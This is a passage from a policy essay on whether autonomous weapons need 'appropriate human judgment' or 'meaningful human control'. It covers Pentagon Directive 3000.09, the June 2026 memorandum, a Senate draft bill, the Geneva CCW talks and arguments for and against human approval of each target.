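Just Security describes a case that the directive leaves unclear. A commander sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives 20 minutes later. At 30 km per hour a tank covers 10 km in that time, so the swarm might have to search more than 300 square kilometres. If it can't distinguish those tanks from others of the same model, it is in effect searching for any tank of that model in the area. Under the directive's glossary, a type of tank doesn't count as a "specific target group", so the swarm has arguably become an autonomous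 weapon in flight, without the senior review.

A bigger problem is that the directive does not apply to systems that aren't weapons, which seems to leave out software that only recommends targets, such as Maven. A missile that flies to coordinates approved by a person is at most semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review either. The strike on the school at Minab therefore probably fell outside the directive's strictest requirements, although AI may have helped to select the target. The Pentagon's responsible AI principles cover software that recommends targets, but they come from a memo, and the director of the GAO review told KJZZ that a memo is not a department instruction.

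### An update that nobody has seen

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) aims mainly to speed up the military's use of AI. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action "as needed". Testers could measure whether a system meets that definition. But corrective action could include repairing the software after a wrong attack, so the definition doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop the attack itself. The memorandum doesn't use the phrase "human judgment".

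A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risks of a quick revision. In his letter (Gallego, 2026), he worried that the changes might speed up fielding, shorten testing and give commanders and operators less scope to use their judgment. Horowitz told NOTUS he was less concerned, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress should write the human role into law.

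The Pentagon had not published an update to its 2023 text by late September, according to *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, a summary of Washington Post reporting in the South Korean newspaper 세계일보. No public report of an update had appeared by early December. The department may have finished one privately, but until it publishes an update, outsiders can judge only the 2023 text.

It had already revised its targeting doctrine, in April 2026, without announcing the change. Doctrine tells forces how to fight and does not approve weapons. Bloomberg saw the revision, and its report in The Straits Times describes a new chapter on the future of targeting. According to the chapter, a human now starts each action, but future systems are expected to have AI start actions while people monitor them, and the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". Other passages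 warn against relying too much on AI output and keep commanders responsible for what their forces do. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply any.

If "monitoring" means that an attack goes ahead unless someone objects, the doctrine describes a future shift from people approving attacks to people vetoing them. Bloomberg's account doesn't mention restricting this shift to missile defence, where a veto is easiest to justify.

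The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, and the draft would set firmer rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would put the directive's phrase and its senior reviews into law. It would also require that operators can supervise a system and intervene or stop it, that fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control, and that the system records the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A new register of failures and near misses would supply some of the figures missing from the accident record. The draft would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

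NOTUS reports that the draft would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, though it doesn't describe what that judgment would involve. This may still be the draft's most useful provision, because it would extend the standard from weapons to targeting software.

These provisions were not yet law in October, when the final bill was still pending, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The committee had also urged the Pentagon to use autonomous weapons as fully as possible, and the department was not waiting for Congress to do so. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command to start work by October 2027. The Pentagon intends to choose its commander by 7 January. If Congress passes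 no law for the command, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

### When the supplier sets the rule

Anthropic provides AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, and its dispute with the Pentagon was partly about who may decide what the person must do. The Straits Times reports that the two fell out because Anthropic insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Just Security dates the dispute to February 2026 and says it also covered other subjects.

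If tests showed that a model was good enough, that would resolve the company's point about reliability, but the company would still demand that a human make the final decision. Both positions are stricter than Directive 3000.09, which lets senior officials approve a weapon that can attack without a final human decision.

The June memorandum's rules on suppliers are directly relevant to such disputes, though it names no company. Agencies must make sure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Waivers last a year at most.

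The government has a strong case against a supplier that could switch off software during an operation. A supplier that refuses a particular use beforehand does less harm, because the military has time to find another supplier. The people who built a model may also know of failures that the buyer's tests missed. Still, a contract is a poor place for a rule about the use of force, because the public may never see its terms and they no longer apply once the military changes supplier.

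### Britain, NATO and Geneva

British rules use both phrases from the international debate. Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on AI, requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education. The ministry's wider policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care, and for clear human responsibility. None of these phrases specifies how many seconds or what evidence a reviewer must have.

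The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons which cause excessive injury or can't be aimed at particular targets. Its members decide by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. In early September 2026 an expert group in Geneva worked on the elements of a possible agreement. According to 세계일보, three anonymous sources told The Washington Post that American and Russian diplomats led about 15 hours of late changes. The sources said these changes removed a requirement that AI weapons work predictably and reliably, a duty to consider ethics, and a rule that a person must review military targets selected by AI before an attack. The American and Russian foreign ministries did not answer the newspaper's questions.

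The Post noted that the deleted clauses resembled parts of the existing American directive. The comparison is fair for reliability, since the directive requires weapons to work as expected in realistic tests. But the clause on human review apparently went further than the directive, which does not generally require a person to check each target.

Campaigners wanted the November review conference to allow one year for negotiating a binding protocol. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a ban on some autonomous weapons and rules for the others. The conference, which ended on 21 November, instead gave an expert group two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a treaty was still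 possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that, in a UN committee the month before, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations.

For a crew, nothing changes before late 2028 at the earliest, and a non-binding text might change little after that.

### What an engineer could test

Just Security notes that neither "appropriate human judgment" nor "meaningful human control" has an agreed definition. In ordinary English, though, people can exercise judgment in advance, while control means being able to change what happens. A captain who sets a firing rule at midnight has used judgment, but nobody controls a shot fired under it at three o'clock unless someone can recognise a wrong track and stop the launch in time.

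The phrases therefore lead to different tests. The table gives one reasonable reading of each.

| Requirement | What a trial could measure | What the trial can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate human judgment (US) | Whether commanders can predict what the weapon will do in unfamiliar situations, and whether it stops at its limits of time and area | How much judgment is appropriate |
| Meaningful human control (campaigners, some British policy) | How many planted errors operators stop before the deadline, including with a jammed link | What share of errors makes control meaningful |
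| Controllability (June memorandum) | How long people take to detect a fault and correct it | Whether correction after an attack is good enough |
| Intervention and records (Senate draft) | Whether the stop command works, and whether investigators can reconstruct the choice of target from the log | Whether the operator had a good reason to intervene |

Suppose a ship's system stays within its sector in every trial, and officers correctly predict its behaviour in 95 of 100 situations. But when testers mislabel a fast-moving track, the crew takes an average of 8 seconds to notice the error and stop the launch, and has only 6 seconds to do so. The system does well on human judgment but badly on human control. A navy could reasonably accept it for missile defence, as long as nobody claims that the crew can correct its mistakes.

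American officials defended the open wording in a 2016 statement at the United Nations, cited by Just Security, saying that the right level of judgment depends on the situation. They have a point, because no single figure would suit both a missile 6 seconds away and a building that could be attacked next week instead, but each weapon could have its own figure. The officials who approve a weapon under the directive already have to confirm that it allows appropriate judgment. They could also write down, for that weapon and that use, how many errors a crew must be able to stop and how quickly. Testers would then have a pass mark, and anyone who later lowered it would have to record the change.

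### For a person at each attack

Ray Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that a person must make the decision to fire in close ground combat. He bases his case on an attack he got wrong. In August 2009, his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that software that looked for contradictions between those reports might have changed the outcome. He still thinks a person must decide, because soldiers use behaviour and context to work out whether a figure in a window is hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot.

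A critic could answer that, in his story, an experienced officer fails despite having every advantage. His contrast between the street and the sky also seems too simple. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, but the *Vincennes*, Patriot and *Gettysburg* shootdowns all happened in the air. His best defence is that those crews didn't know the aircraft's identity, which equipment could in principle supply. No sensor can directly measure what the figure in the window intends. His argument is therefore stronger when an attack depends on someone's intentions than when it depends on what an object is.

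The law of war gives a second reason. Attackers have to distinguish military targets from civilians and must not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. No formula converts civilian harm into military advantage, so somebody has to judge whether the harm would be excessive. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires the people who "plan or decide upon" an attack to take precautions.

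But one attack can include many shots. A captain who orders the defence of a ship against a raid may lawfully make one decision that covers four missiles, so the law's demand for judgment does not by itself require a person to approve every target. Supporters of individual approval can fairly reply that the same protocol also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and that this can't become apparent to anyone if nobody is watching. This matters more when a weapon searches a wider area or searches for longer.

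The third argument is accountability. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. When no person has chosen the target, investigators may find that a programmer, a buyer, a tester and a commander each contributed a little and that none of them expected that attack.

### Against it

Massed attacks are the hardest case for requiring a person to approve each shot. If 30 drones reach a base's defences within 90 seconds and an officer needs 10 seconds for each, the officer can approve only 9 shots, leaving 21 drones that nobody fires on. Few supporters of human control would insist on individual approval here. The officer could instead approve the defence against the whole raid, and the directive already exempts such defences from senior review. People can't approve every defensive shot, but that is no reason to let software choose which buildings to attack.

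Jamming is a better argument for autonomy in attack, because an operator who has lost contact with a drone can't approve its attacks. Just Security reports that in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could carry on if they lost the signal. It also describes Russia's V2U drone, which can reportedly find, choose and attack targets with no operator involved. Jamming justifies letting a drone finish an attack that a person has chosen, but it is a much weaker reason to let the drone choose the target, except for a military that would rather risk a wrong attack than lose the drone.

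A human reviewer can be useful even if the software makes fewer mistakes, as the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations showed. A general claim that people or machines are more accurate therefore does little to show whether human review should be required.

Approval can also be a formality. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male satisfies a rule that requires human approval, and the rule may make everyone else less careful. It would make more sense for the rule to define a valid approval than to treat the step as worthless, as critics sometimes do. The rule could require a minimum time and a check against a source other than the record that produced the target, and the attack would wait until those conditions were met.

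The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish identified another danger in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a complex automated system, the human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447. The reprimand that an Army board recommended for the Patriot tactical director in 2003 fits her description well.

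Some official language does the same. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS also said that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is correct, since nobody can discipline a program, but it leaves out the companies that built the tool and the officials who tested and bought it.

Removing the operator would not solve this, because there might then be nobody to hold responsible. It is fair to hold operators responsible for an approval if they had enough time, evidence and authority to refuse. In other cases, investigators need the kind of records that the Senate draft would require, which could show whether the error began with the operator, the software or an old database.

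### Certify the weapon, or decide earlier

Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who led the Tomahawk and drone experiments described earlier, proposed a different requirement in 2019. She thought "meaningful human control" was too vague to use in regulation, and that people under pressure make too many targeting errors to serve as the safeguard. She argued that militaries should instead aim for "meaningful human certification", with proof that a weapon can identify targets at least as well as people.

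This sets a standard that can be measured, which is a great advantage. If people misidentify 5 per cent of targets in a trial and the weapon misidentifies 2 per cent, the weapon should make about 30 fewer mistakes over 1,000 similar attacks. Ruling out an error rate as high as 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a mistake, which is feasible for software running on recorded data but slow and expensive in the field.

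The certificate is valid only while conditions in the war resemble those in the trial. An enemy will look for conditions in which the weapon fails, and an update may change what those are. A trial also can't certify that a weapon weighs civilian harm correctly, because experts would often disagree about the right answer. At Minab, a perfect certificate for the missile would not have helped, since the fault was in the target record. Those who share Cummings's view could reply that militaries should then certify the whole process, including its data and the people in it. That seems right, because a reviewer who has never been tested with a planted error has no better claim to trust than an untested program.

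Others would keep the human decision but make it earlier, when people have hours to think instead of seconds. Devitt's advance directives and the captain's sector and time limits both do this, and the American directive's limits on time and area depend on the same idea. An early decision can go out of date, as the captain's did, but a person with 6 seconds to decide may not know what is in the sector either. That reply works for a missile raid but not for an attack on a house, because someone can usually look again before the attack.

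"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is therefore a reasonable principle, but it isn't enough as a requirement. For defence against fast missiles, the rule should require narrow limits, an expiry time and proof that the system behaves safely when its identification equipment fails. For planned strikes, and any attack that depends on judging what people intend, a person should have to approve each target. Reviewers should also have to catch a stated share of planted errors in trials.

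That would restrict commanders, and it should. If trials showed that reviewers needed 20 minutes per target to meet the standard, a headquarters with seven on duty could approve about 500 targets a day. A commander who wanted 1,000 would have to find seven more reviewers or ask a senior official to lower the standard in writing.
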